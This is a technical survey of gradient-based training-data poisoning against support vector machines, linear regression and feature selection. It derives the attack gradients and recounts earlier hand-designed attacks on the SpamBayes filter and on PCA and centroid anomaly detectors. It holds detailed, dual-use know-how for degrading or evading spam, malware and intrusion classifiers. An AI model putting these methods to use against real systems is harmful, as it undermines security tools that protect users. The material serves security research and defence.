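# Gradient-Based Poisoning of Support Vector Machines, Regression and Feature Selection

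## Convex learners and what an attacker can do to their training data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker plants a few examples whose values they control, called poisoning points, in the training set. The model's owner unknowingly trains on the mixture, and the resulting model makes more errors. In gradient-based poisoning, the attacker differentiates the trained model's error with respect to a poisoning point, moves the point a small step in the direction that raises the error, retrains the model, and repeats.

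*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied this procedure to the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier then common in spam and malware detection. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) applied it to methods that choose which measurements a model should use, and *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) applied it to linear regression. All of these learners are convex, meaning that every local minimum of their training problem is also a global one. Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker must numerically approximate a derivative for a neural network that is available in closed form for a convex learner.

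Linear models are still used where nobody fully controls the data. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) list aircraft-engine monitoring, drug development, hedge funds, predictive maintenance and quality control among the uses of regression. The training data there often comes from partly trusted supply chains or from networked sensors that are easy to compromise. For kernel classifiers, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) name malware detection, intrusion detection and spam filtering in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. They see the main opportunity for poisoning in systems that retrain on data collected during operation.

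### Training as minimisation

A supervised learner starts from $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$. Each $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, the features. Each $y_i$ is the value the model should predict: a label, $-1$ or $+1$, in classification, or a number, the response, in regression. A linear model computes

$$f(x) = w^\top x + b,$$

where the vector $w$ holds one weight per feature and the number $b$ is the bias. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

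$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}}, w, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the training set, the loss $\ell$ measures the error on one example, the penalty $\Omega$ grows with the size of the weights, and the constant $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is meant to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

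In regression the loss is the squared error $(f(x_i) - y_i)^2$, and its average over the examples is the mean squared error (MSE). Four standard methods share this loss and differ only in $\Omega$.

| Method | Penalty $\Omega(w)$ | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares (OLS) | $0$ | none |
| Ridge regression | $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ (half the sum of squares) | shrinks all of them, seldom to exactly zero |
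| LASSO | $\lVert w\rVert_1$ (sum of absolute values) | sets many to exactly zero |
| Elastic net | $\rho\lVert w\rVert_1 + (1-\rho)\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, with $0<\rho<1$ | a mixture of ridge and LASSO |

A feature with weight zero does not affect the prediction, so LASSO selects features as it fits the model. Ridge can also be used to select features if the user ranks them by absolute weight and keeps the top $k$. Xiao and colleagues multiply the squared error by ½, so some of their formulas differ from those of Jagielski and colleagues by a factor of two.

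The SVM is a classifier, and its prediction is the sign of $f(x)$. Among the boundaries that separate two classes it looks for the one with the widest empty strip, the margin, on either side. Real classes overlap, so the soft-margin SVM lets some examples violate the margin at a price:

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12 w^\top w + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0.$$

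The slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which $y_i f(x_i)$ falls short of 1. At the optimum it equals the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1 - y_i f(x_i))$, which is zero for an example on the correct side and outside the margin, and otherwise grows linearly with the shortfall. The constant $C > 0$ is the amount each unit of slack adds to the objective. Dividing the objective by $nC$ gives the general form above, with the ridge penalty and $\lambda = 1/(nC)$, so a large $C$ means weak regularization.

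Solvers often work on an equivalent problem, the dual, which has one unknown $\alpha_i$ per training example in place of one weight per feature:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \tfrac12\alpha^\top Q\alpha - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i y_i = 0,\ \ 0\le\alpha_i\le C,$$

with $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K_{ij}$ and $K_{ij} = x_i^\top x_j$. The weights follow from the dual solution as $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$. This expression already tells an attacker a good deal. One example contributes at most $C\lVert x_i\rVert$ to the length of $w$, so the influence of a single point depends on $C$ and on how large its features may be.

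The data enter the dual only through inner products, so we can replace $x_i^\top x_j$ with a kernel function $k(x_i, x_j)$ without changing the rest of the problem. The kernel equals an inner product in some richer feature space and gives a curved boundary in the original one. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2)$, where $\gamma$ sets how fast similarity decreases with distance. The prediction becomes the sign of $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i k(x_i, x) + b$.

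### What convexity gives the attacker

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. Squared error, hinge loss and all the penalties in the table are convex in $w$ and $b$, and so are their sums. An attacker who runs the same training problem on the same data therefore reaches the same minimum value as the owner, whatever solver or starting point either of them used. (Ties can occur: OLS with more features than examples has many equally good solutions. The ridge penalty with $\lambda > 0$ removes them.)

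Convexity also supplies a set of equations that pin the solution down. For a general problem, minimise $F(\theta)$ subject to $g_j(\theta)\le 0$ and $h_i(\theta)=0$, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions at a point $\theta$ are

$$\nabla F(\theta) + \sum_j \nu_j\nabla g_j(\theta) + \sum_i \mu_i\nabla h_i(\theta) = 0,$$
$$g_j(\theta)\le 0,\quad h_i(\theta)=0,\quad \nu_j\ge 0,\quad \nu_j\,g_j(\theta)=0.$$

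The numbers $\nu_j$ and $\mu_i$ are multipliers, one per constraint. The first line requires that the constraints block every direction in which $F$ decreases. The final product, called complementary slackness, makes $\nu_j$ zero for every constraint that is not tight. Farina (2025), in *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*, proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for a minimum if the objective is convex, the equality constraints are linear, the inequality constraints are convex, and some point satisfies the inequalities strictly (Slater's condition). The SVM meets Slater's condition because its slacks can always be made large enough to satisfy every inequality strictly.

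OLS and ridge have no constraints, so only the first line survives, without multipliers. For ridge it reads

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)x_i + \lambda w = 0, \qquad \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big) = 0.$$

LASSO needs one adjustment because the absolute value has no derivative at zero. A vector $r$ replaces $w$ in the first equation. Its component $r_k$ is the sign of $w_k$ where $w_k\neq 0$, and some number between $-1$ and $+1$ where $w_k = 0$. The attacker needs a definite slope in both cases, and Xiao and colleagues observe that the equation determines $r$ at the optimum, since every other term in it is known.

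Complementary slackness sorts an SVM's training set into three groups. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues used these groups to track how the solution changes as a point moves.

| Kind of point | Dual weight | Position | Effect of a small move of the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin point | $0<\alpha_i<C$ | exactly on the margin, $y_i f(x_i)=1$ | the dual weights of the margin points readjust and the boundary shifts |
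| Error point | $\alpha_i=C$ | inside the margin or misclassified, $y_i f(x_i)<1$ | its own weight stays at $C$, but the boundary still shifts |
| Reserve point | $\alpha_i=0$ | beyond the margin, $y_i f(x_i)>1$ | none |

Except for borderline ties, every example belongs to exactly one row. A poisoning point that moves into the reserve group no longer has any influence, and its gradient is zero.

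The optimality conditions are useful to an attacker because they are equations in both the model and the data. If one training point moves slightly, the solution must also move for the equations to hold, and differentiating the equations gives the rate at which it moves. This rate is the implicit gradient, and every attack in the 2012 to 2018 line of work computes some version of it.

### The attack as a nested problem

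Let $\mathcal{D}_p$ be a set of $p$ poisoning points, and let $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}$ be $m$ clean examples that the attacker holds out from training. Write $\theta$ for the trained parameters, $w$ and $b$ together. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_p}\ \mathcal{W}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}, \theta^\star) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}}\cup\mathcal{D}_p,\theta),$$

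with every poisoning point inside some permitted range. The outer objective $\mathcal{W}$ is the validation loss: the sum of hinge losses over $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}$ in the SVM attack, the MSE over $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}$ in regression. The attacker uses held-out data because the aim is to raise the error on inputs the model has not seen. Xiao and colleagues did without a separate set and maximised the learner's own objective on the clean training points, leaving the poisoning points out of the sum.

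An optimisation with a second optimisation among its constraints is a nested, or bilevel, problem. Evaluating each candidate $\mathcal{D}_p$ requires a full training run. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, note that such problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them in reasonable time. Their attack, like the others here, replaces the inner minimisation with its KKT conditions. For a convex learner this is equivalent, because the points that satisfy the conditions are exactly the minima. For a neural network, saddle points and poor local minima would also satisfy the conditions.

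The exchange does not make the outer problem convex. Training is convex in $\theta$ with the data held fixed, whereas the attacker varies the data. A small example shows how much difference that makes. Take least squares through the origin, $f(x)=wx$, and ten clean points that lie exactly on the line $y=x$, with squared features that sum to 10. The fitted slope is 1. The attacker adds one point with response $-1$ and may place its feature $x_c$ anywhere between $-5$ and $5$. The new slope is

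$$w(x_c) = \frac{10 - x_c}{10 + x_c^2}.$$

On validation points from the same line, with an average squared feature of 1, the MSE is $(w-1)^2$. It has three local maxima in the permitted range of $x_c$, even though the training problem is convex and has a unique solution at every $x_c$. At $x_c=5$ the slope drops to 0.14 and the MSE reaches 0.73. At $x_c=-5$ the slope is 0.43 and the MSE is 0.33. The third maximum, near $x_c=-0.49$, is tiny, with a slope of 1.02 and an MSE below 0.001. An attacker who uses gradient ascent reaches the highest maximum, at $x_c=5$, when starting to the right of zero. Starting to the left of $-1$ leads to $x_c=-5$ and less than half the damage, and starting between $-1$ and zero leads to the tiny maximum and almost no damage.

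The attacker's problem is non-convex even when only the response $y_c$ of the poisoning point can change. The OLS and ridge solutions are linear in $y_c$, so the validation MSE is an upward-opening parabola in $y_c$. Its maximum lies at one end of the permitted range, and is easy to find only because a single variable has just two ends to check. In the SVM, the poisoning point affects the validation loss through the product of its dual weight and its kernel values. Both change as the point moves, and the loss is flat wherever it becomes a reserve point.

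### Goal, knowledge and capability

An attack result is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker wanted, knew and could do, and Biggio and colleagues organised their 2014 framework around these three factors. The attacks here are nearly always availability attacks, which try to raise the model's error on all inputs. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from targeted attacks, which aim at chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks, which make the model misbehave when a particular pattern appears. The nested problem also covers targeted attacks if the attacker evaluates $\mathcal{W}$ only on the chosen inputs.

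An attacker with perfect knowledge has the actual training set, the feature representation and the learning algorithm, and can therefore reproduce the trained model. An attacker with limited knowledge has the features and the algorithm but only a substitute training set from the same source. This attacker optimises the poisoning points against the substitute set, then injects them into the real one. Jagielski and colleagues call the two cases white-box and black-box. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use "limited knowledge" differently, for an attacker who has the training data but does not know which defence the owner has installed.

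The 2012 SVM paper acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume the attacker has perfect knowledge. The usual reason for assuming it anyway is that it reveals the worst case, and in 2014 Biggio and colleagues wrote of computing the maximum error rate an adversary can cause. But when the attacker's objective has several local maxima, gradient ascent finds one that may not be the highest, so the measured damage is only a lower bound on what the attacker can do.

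Capability covers which values the attacker may set, and within what limits. Most attacks confine the poisoning point to a box, $x_{\mathrm{lb}}\le x_c\le x_{\mathrm{ub}}$, which gives each feature its own lower and upper bounds. Without a box, the problem may have no solution, because with a linear kernel the validation loss grows without limit as the poisoning point moves away. Regression studies commonly rescale all features and responses to between 0 and 1 and let the attacker use the whole range. In experiments on malicious PDF files with keyword counts as features, Xiao and colleagues capped each count at 20 before rescaling, because an attacker who could add unlimited keywords could influence training arbitrarily. A box leaves out some real constraints. Keyword counts are whole numbers, features may depend on one another, and the attacker has to produce an actual file or email with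 the computed features.

Labels are a separate difficulty for the attacker, because somebody else often assigns them. If a company collects malware with decoy machines and labels it with anti-virus software, the attacker needs a poisoning sample that the software will label as the attacker wishes. A shared spam filter that retrains on its users' labels gives the attacker far more control, because an attacker with an ordinary account can label any email that arrives in it. In the 2012 SVM attack, the attacker chooses a label at the start, typically by copying a clean point and flipping its class, and then changes only the features. In regression, the response is a number that the attacker can also tune, and Jagielski and colleagues optimise it jointly with the features.

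The number of poisoning points is the last limit, and papers count it in two ways. If the attacker adds $p$ points to $n$ clean ones, the ratio $p/n$ gives added points per clean point, while the poison fraction is

$$\frac{p}{n+p},$$

the share of the final training set that the attacker controls. Adding 75 points to 300 gives 25% by the first measure and 20% by the second. Xiao and colleagues report exactly this case as 20%. Jagielski and colleagues also report the poison fraction, though a misprint puts $n$ for $p$ in the numerator of their formula. The two measures nearly agree at a few per cent and separate as the attack grows, until equal numbers of clean and poisoned points make 100% by one count and 50% by the other.

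Few earlier studies use a poison fraction above 20%, on the grounds that an attacker can control only a small share of the participants in a crowdsourcing project or of the packets on a network. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues dispute this for sensor data. Industrial plants tend to buy their devices from a few suppliers, so an attacker can use one vulnerability to compromise many devices with almost no extra effort. Such an attacker may prefer many slightly altered points to a few extreme ones.

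## 2000 to 2011: exact SVM updates and the first hand-designed poisoning

To poison an SVM using gradients, an attacker must know how the trained solution changes when one example is added. Cauwenberghs and Poggio derived this change in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (2000), although their goal was to train SVMs on data that arrives one example at a time. An existing shortcut retrained on only the support vectors (the examples with nonzero dual weight) and the new data, which gave approximate results. Their method updates the exact solution for $n$ examples to the exact solution for $n+1$.

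### Adding one example

Let $g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1$ be the amount by which example $i$ clears the margin. In terms of the dual weights,

$$g_i = \sum_j Q_{ij}\alpha_j + y_i b - 1.$$

The KKT conditions determine whether $g_i$ is positive, negative or zero for each kind of point, with $g_i = 0$ for margin points. The dual constraint $\sum_j y_j\alpha_j = 0$ must also hold.

A new example $c$ enters with $\alpha_c = 0$, which leaves the conditions of all the old examples intact. If $g_c > 0$, then $c$ is a reserve point and the old solution is already the new one. Otherwise the algorithm raises $\alpha_c$ gradually. Every increase changes $g_i$ across the training set, so the bias and the weights of the margin points have to shift in compensation, while error points stay at $C$ and reserve points at zero. With $S$ for the set of margin points, the changes are

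$$\Delta g_i = Q_{ic}\,\Delta\alpha_c + \sum_{j\in S} Q_{ij}\,\Delta\alpha_j + y_i\,\Delta b, \qquad 0 = y_c\,\Delta\alpha_c + \sum_{j\in S} y_j\,\Delta\alpha_j.$$

Margin points must remain on the margin, so $\Delta g_i = 0$ for every $i$ in $S$. This gives a linear system with exactly as many equations as unknowns:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_S^\top \\ y_S & Q_{SS}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\Delta b\\ \Delta\alpha_S\end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix} y_c\\ Q_{Sc}\end{bmatrix}\Delta\alpha_c.$$

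The matrix on the left is called bordered, because a row and a column of labels frame the kernel matrix of the margin points. Let $R$ be its inverse. The vector $\beta = -R\,[\,y_c;\,Q_{Sc}\,]$ then holds the rates of change: $\Delta b = \beta_0\,\Delta\alpha_c$ and $\Delta\alpha_j = \beta_j\,\Delta\alpha_c$. Putting these back into the first equation gives the rate for every other example,

$$\Delta g_i = \gamma_i\,\Delta\alpha_c, \qquad \gamma_i = Q_{ic} + \sum_{j\in S}Q_{ij}\beta_j + y_i\beta_0.$$

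Cauwenberghs and Poggio show that $\gamma_c$ is a squared distance in the kernel's feature space, so it cannot be negative. Raising $\alpha_c$ therefore moves the new point towards the margin or leaves it where it is.

These rates hold only while no example changes kind. The algorithm computes how much $\alpha_c$ can grow before each possible change and increases it by the smallest of these amounts. *Incremental Support Vector Learning* (Laskov, Gehl and colleagues, 2006) gives the formulas.

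| Change | Possible when | Increase in $\alpha_c$ that brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| New point reaches the margin | $\gamma_c>0$ | $-g_c/\gamma_c$ |
| New point becomes an error point | always | $C-\alpha_c$ |
| Margin point becomes an error point | $\beta_j>0$ | $(C-\alpha_j)/\beta_j$ |
| Margin point becomes a reserve point | $\beta_j<0$ | $-\alpha_j/\beta_j$ |
| Error point reaches the margin | $\gamma_i>0$ | $-g_i/\gamma_i$ |
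| Reserve point reaches the margin | $\gamma_i<0$ | $-g_i/\gamma_i$ |

Either of the first two changes completes the update. After any other change, the algorithm revises $S$, recomputes the rates and continues raising $\alpha_c$.

A case with one feature, a linear kernel and $C=1$ illustrates the procedure. The training set starts with a negative example at $-1$ and a positive one at $+1$. The solution is $f(x)=x$, and both are margin points with weight 0.5. A positive example is then added at 0.5, where $g_c=-0.5$. The linear system gives a rate of $-0.75$ for the weight of the point at $+1$, $0.25$ for the point at $-1$, and zero for both the bias and $g_c$. As $\alpha_c$ grows, weight shifts from the point at $+1$ to the new point, and the boundary stays still. At $\alpha_c = 2/3$ the weight of the point at $+1$ reaches zero and it becomes a reserve point. Only the point at $-1$ is left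 in $S$, and $\gamma_c$ jumps from 0 to 2.25. After $\alpha_c$ increases by a further $2/9$, the new point reaches the margin and the update is complete. The solution is now $f(x) = (4x+1)/3$, and the boundary has moved from 0 to $-0.25$.

Inverting the bordered matrix afresh after each change would be slow. But $S$ gains or loses one point at a time, so the algorithm can correct the stored inverse. When a point $k$ joins $S$,

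$$R \leftarrow \begin{bmatrix} R & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix} + \frac{1}{\kappa}\begin{bmatrix}\beta^{(k)}\\ 1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\beta^{(k)\top} & 1\end{bmatrix},$$

where $\beta^{(k)} = -R\,[\,y_k;\,Q_{Sk}\,]$ and $\kappa = Q_{kk} + [\,y_k,\ Q_{Sk}^\top\,]\,\beta^{(k)}$. When $k$ leaves, every remaining entry becomes $R_{ij} - R_{ik}R_{kj}/R_{kk}$, and the row and column of $k$ disappear. Both corrections take time quadratic in the size of $R$.

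### Removing an example

The procedure also runs backwards. Lowering $\alpha_c$ to zero, with the same compensating shifts, gives the exact solution for the training set without $c$. Cauwenberghs and Poggio used this to compute the leave-one-out error without the usual $n$ training runs. This error is the share of training examples that the SVM misclassifies when each is left out of training in turn.

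The algorithm skips reserve points because removing them changes nothing. It immediately counts any example with $g_c < -1$ as an error, since the example is already misclassified. For each remaining example, it lowers $\alpha_c$ and tracks $g_c$, which can only fall or stay level. The example counts as an error if $g_c$ drops below $-1$ before $\alpha_c$ reaches zero, and as correct otherwise. The whole pass takes about as much computation as the incremental training did.

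An approximation that takes less computation measures the slope of $g_c$ at the start and extrapolates it to $\alpha_c=0$. Cauwenberghs and Poggio found it satisfactory in most cases but not all, and it fails in the example above. When the point at 0.5 is removed, the slope starts at 2.25, and extrapolating over the point's weight of $8/9$ predicts $g_c=-2$, a misclassification. But after $2/9$ of weight has been removed, the old neighbour returns to the margin, the slope drops to zero, and $g_c$ stops at $-0.5$, so the point is still classified correctly. A slope computed for one set of margin points can be badly wrong once that set changes, and the gradients in the later attacks have the same weakness.

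### Cost and implementation

Six years later, Laskov and colleagues knew of no successful practical application of the method, and they set out to find why it was hard to implement well.

They first proved that the algorithm cannot get stuck with a point joining the margin set and dropping straight out again without progress, provided the kernel matrix is positive semi-definite, as it is for any valid kernel. Under this condition, $\kappa$ is never negative, and when a point joins, its weight starts to rise from zero if it was a reserve point or fall from $C$ if it was an error point. Points with $\kappa=0$ have to stay out of $S$ because they would make the bordered matrix singular. They also covered the case of an empty margin set, where there is no matrix to invert and the bias can move freely until an example reaches the margin.

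The computation for one step, from one change of kind to the next, grows quadratically with the number of examples learned so far. The number of steps is harder to bound. It depends on how often examples change kind, and in the worst case it could grow exponentially, as it can in linear programming. Many examples need no steps because they enter as reserve points.

On the MNIST handwritten digits, Laskov and colleagues found that a Matlab version spent most of its time copying scattered matrix entries. They rewrote it in C++ so that the main multiplication ran along whole stored rows, and reported a speed-up of 5 to 20 times. With an RBF kernel, the new version learned 28,000 examples before it ran out of memory at about 3 gigabytes. They thought the exact method was unlikely to scale beyond tens of thousands of examples.

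That is enough for many poisoning experiments, in which the attacker moves a point slightly and needs the new solution each time. The 2012 SVM attack, which Pavel Laskov later wrote with Battista Biggio and Blaine Nelson, uses incremental updates to compute these solutions.

### Poisoning designed by hand

Nelson had come to the subject through spam filters and network security. He was part of a Berkeley group that drew up an early taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). The taxonomy separates attacks on training data from attacks on a trained model, and attacks that cause false alarms from those that let something harmful through.

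The group's best-known target was SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurs in the spam and legitimate mail it was trained on, then combines the scores of the words in a message. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) considers an attacker who sends emails that the victim correctly labels as spam and then trains on. If these emails are full of ordinary words, the spam scores of those words rise, and the filter becomes more likely to mark legitimate mail containing them as spam.

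The best attack email contains every possible word, so the attacker does not need to search for it. This is because adding a word to the email does not change any other word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's spam score. A dictionary approximates this email, and a list of 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups approximates it better because it also includes slang and misspellings. With the Usenet list, a poison fraction of 1% (101 emails added to 10,000) made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The poison fraction understates the attacker's share of the data because the attack emails are so long. At 2%, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the clean mail together.

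Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence similar to leave-one-out. It trains small filters with and without a suspect email and rejects the email if including it lowers accuracy too much. In a preliminary test, this caught every dictionary email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against a narrower attack, in which the attacker fills the email with words expected in one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid, because the damage barely affects how the filter classifies existing mail.

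Attacks on network monitors had the opposite aim, to make the monitor miss something. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector that uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the few directions in which data vary most. The detector treats the main directions of variation in traffic as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic lies outside them. An attacker who plans to flood a network along some route can add fluctuating junk traffic, or chaff, to that route during the training week. This increases the variation along the route, so the detector treats it as normal and misses the later flood. On data from Abilene, the Internet2 backbone, the detector missed 4% of floods after clean training. Chaff that raised traffic on the poisoned links by an average of 10%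 increased the miss rate to 24%. An attacker who increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks had a 50% chance of evading detection.

Gradients did appear in this work. In a fuller study, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, included an attacker who knows the traffic on every link, future traffic included, and can add chaff anywhere. The exact problem has PCA training among its constraints and was too hard to solve analytically. They simplified it to

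$$\max_{C\ge 0}\ \lVert(\bar Y + C)\,a_f\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to a limit on total chaff},$$

where $\bar Y$ is the matrix of centred traffic measurements, $C$ (here a matrix) is the chaff, and $a_f$ marks the links on the target route. Gradient steps, each followed by a projection back into the permitted range, solve this version. The trained model no longer appears in it, though, so nobody had to differentiate through training. At 10% extra traffic this attacker evaded the detector 38% of the time. Rubinstein and colleagues regarded such knowledge as unrealistic and used the case to explore the limits of chaff attacks.

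The most complete analysis concerned the simplest detector. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, took a detector that stores the mean of its training points and flags anything further than a radius $r$ from it. The attacker wants it to accept one particular malicious point outside the sphere, and may send new points that the detector accepts and learns from. The best point to send has a closed form,

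$$x = m + r\,a,$$

where $m$ is the current mean and the unit vector $a$ points from the original mean towards the target. It lies at the very edge of the sphere, and each such point drags the mean along.

How fast the mean moves depends on which old points, if any, the detector discards. If it keeps all its data, $i$ attack points added to $n$ initial ones move the mean by at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii. If it holds the sample size at $n$ and discards an average or random old point for each new one, the mean moves by $i/n$ radii (in expectation, for random removal). With $n=1000$, shifting the mean by three radii takes at least 19,000 attack points if the detector keeps all its data, and 3,000 if it holds the sample size fixed. If the detector instead discards the new point's nearest neighbour, the attacker has to solve a small constrained optimisation for each candidate to replace. In Kloft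 and Laskov's simulations of this rule, the attack still moved the mean steadily and linearly, and faster in higher dimensions.

If the attacker controls only a fraction $\nu$ of incoming points and the detector accepts all the innocent ones, the expected displacement levels off at $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, however long the attack lasts. If 5% of traffic is malicious, the limit is about 0.05 radii.

None of these attacks carries over to an SVM. For the spam filter and the centroid detector, an attacker can write an explicit formula for the effect of a training point, and for PCA they can write an approximate one. The best attack is then to move the point as far as allowed in a direction known in advance. With an SVM, the attacker chooses the point's features and perhaps its label, but training determines its dual weight and also readjusts the weights of other points. Moving a point further out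 can even be useless if it becomes a reserve point.

Kernels add a second obstacle. When the centroid detector uses a kernel, the formula for the best attack point gives a location in the kernel's feature space. Biggio and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that an attacker has to submit an actual input and has no practical way to reach a chosen location in that space.

The incremental SVM equations describe how all the weights change together as the new point's weight varies, but they hold that point's features fixed. An attacker needs the implicit gradient with respect to those features, which Biggio and colleagues later derived.

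## 2012: gradient ascent on a training point of an SVM

The 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues adds one point to an SVM's training data and optimises that point's features. The attacker keeps the label $y_c$ fixed and adjusts $x_c$ so that the SVM trained with the point performs as badly as possible on clean data. The class named by the label is called the attacking class, and the other is the attacked class. For example, if an image of a 7 is labelled "1", the 1s are the attacking class and the 7s are the attacked class.

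The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and won the conference's Test of Time Award ten years later (ICML, *Test of Time Award*, 2022). The award committee considered it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of time award announced* (2022).

### The slope of the validation loss

With $m$ validation examples, the attacker maximises the total hinge loss

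$$L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\,1-y_k f(x_k)\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,\,-g_k),$$

where $g_k = y_k f(x_k) - 1$, as before. With the poisoning point's term written separately,

$$g_k = \sum_{j\neq c} Q_{kj}\alpha_j + Q_{kc}\alpha_c + y_k b - 1.$$

Moving $x_c$ changes this expression directly through $Q_{kc}$, which contains the kernel value between the poisoning point and the validation example. It also changes the expression indirectly, because the solution of the training problem then has different dual weights and a different bias.

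The hinge loss has a kink at $g_k=0$, where it has no derivative. Biggio and colleagues therefore sum only over the examples with $g_k<0$, which are the ones with a positive loss. Each of these contributes $-g_k$ to $L$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c} = -\sum_{k:\,g_k<0}\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_c}.$$

By the product rule,

$$\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_c} = \sum_{j\in S}Q_{kj}\frac{\partial\alpha_j}{\partial x_c} + \alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c} + y_k\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}.$$

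The first sum runs over only the set $S$ of margin points because, during a small enough move, error points stay at weight $C$ and reserve points at zero. The expression also has no term for a change in $\alpha_c$, so it assumes the poisoning point's weight stays fixed.

### How the trained SVM responds

The derivatives of the weights and the bias are still unknown, and the KKT conditions supply them. Every margin point has to stay exactly on the margin while $x_c$ moves, and the weighted labels still have to sum to zero. Differentiating both requirements gives, for each $i$ in $S$,

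$$\sum_{j\in S}Q_{ij}\frac{\partial\alpha_j}{\partial x_c} + \alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{ic}}{\partial x_c} + y_i\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c} = 0, \qquad \sum_{j\in S}y_j\frac{\partial\alpha_j}{\partial x_c}=0.$$

In matrix form this is

$$\begin{bmatrix}0 & y_S^\top\\ y_S & Q_{SS}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial b/\partial x_c\\ \partial\alpha_S/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix} = -\,\alpha_c\begin{bmatrix}0\\ \partial Q_{Sc}/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix}.$$

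The matrix is the same bordered matrix used in incremental SVM training, and only the right-hand side is new. Incremental training increases the weight of a new point at a fixed position, while the attack moves the point and keeps its weight fixed.

Let $R$ again be the inverse of the bordered matrix. Substituting the solution into the slope of the loss gives the SVM poisoning gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c} = -\,\alpha_c\sum_{k:\,g_k<0}\left(\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c} - \begin{bmatrix}y_k & Q_{kS}\end{bmatrix}R\begin{bmatrix}0\\ \partial Q_{Sc}/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix}\right).$$

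The first term in the large brackets is the direct effect of the poisoning point on validation example $k$. The second is the effect of the margin points readjusting, which can cancel some or all of the first.

An attacker could estimate the same slope without this algebra by nudging $x_c$ and retraining. *SVM Poisoning*, a web write-up that reimplements the attack for linear SVMs, first used this method. The estimate needs two training runs per feature, one on each side of the current position, so a single step on a 784-pixel image takes 1,568 runs. The formula needs one trained SVM and one inverse, because $R$ is the same for every feature.

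### Checking the printed formula

Biggio and colleagues write the gradient in a longer form, with the inverse multiplied out:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c} = \sum_{k}\left\{M_k\frac{\partial Q_{Sc}}{\partial x_c}+\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c}\right\}\alpha_c, \qquad M_k = -\frac1\zeta\Big(Q_{kS}\big(\zeta Q_{SS}^{-1}-\upsilon\upsilon^\top\big)+y_k\upsilon^\top\Big),$$

where the vector $\upsilon$ solves $Q_{SS}\,\upsilon = y_S$ and the number $\zeta$ equals $y_S^\top\upsilon$. The expression in braces, times $\alpha_c$, is exactly $\partial g_k/\partial x_c$. But the loss contains $-g_k$, so the sum should have a minus sign in front of it. An attacker who followed the printed version would move the point downhill and make the SVM better on the validation set. The errors in the experiments go up, so the slip is presumably in the text and not in the code that produced them.

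The minus sign is also missing from the 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), by Ambra Demontis, Biggio and others, includes it and explicitly sums only over validation points with a positive loss. Its formula agrees with the derivation above if the poisoning point's dual weight carries the sign of its label. In a second misprint, the conference version by Biggio and colleagues omits a factor $\zeta$ in front of $Q_{SS}^{-1}$, which a later revision restores.

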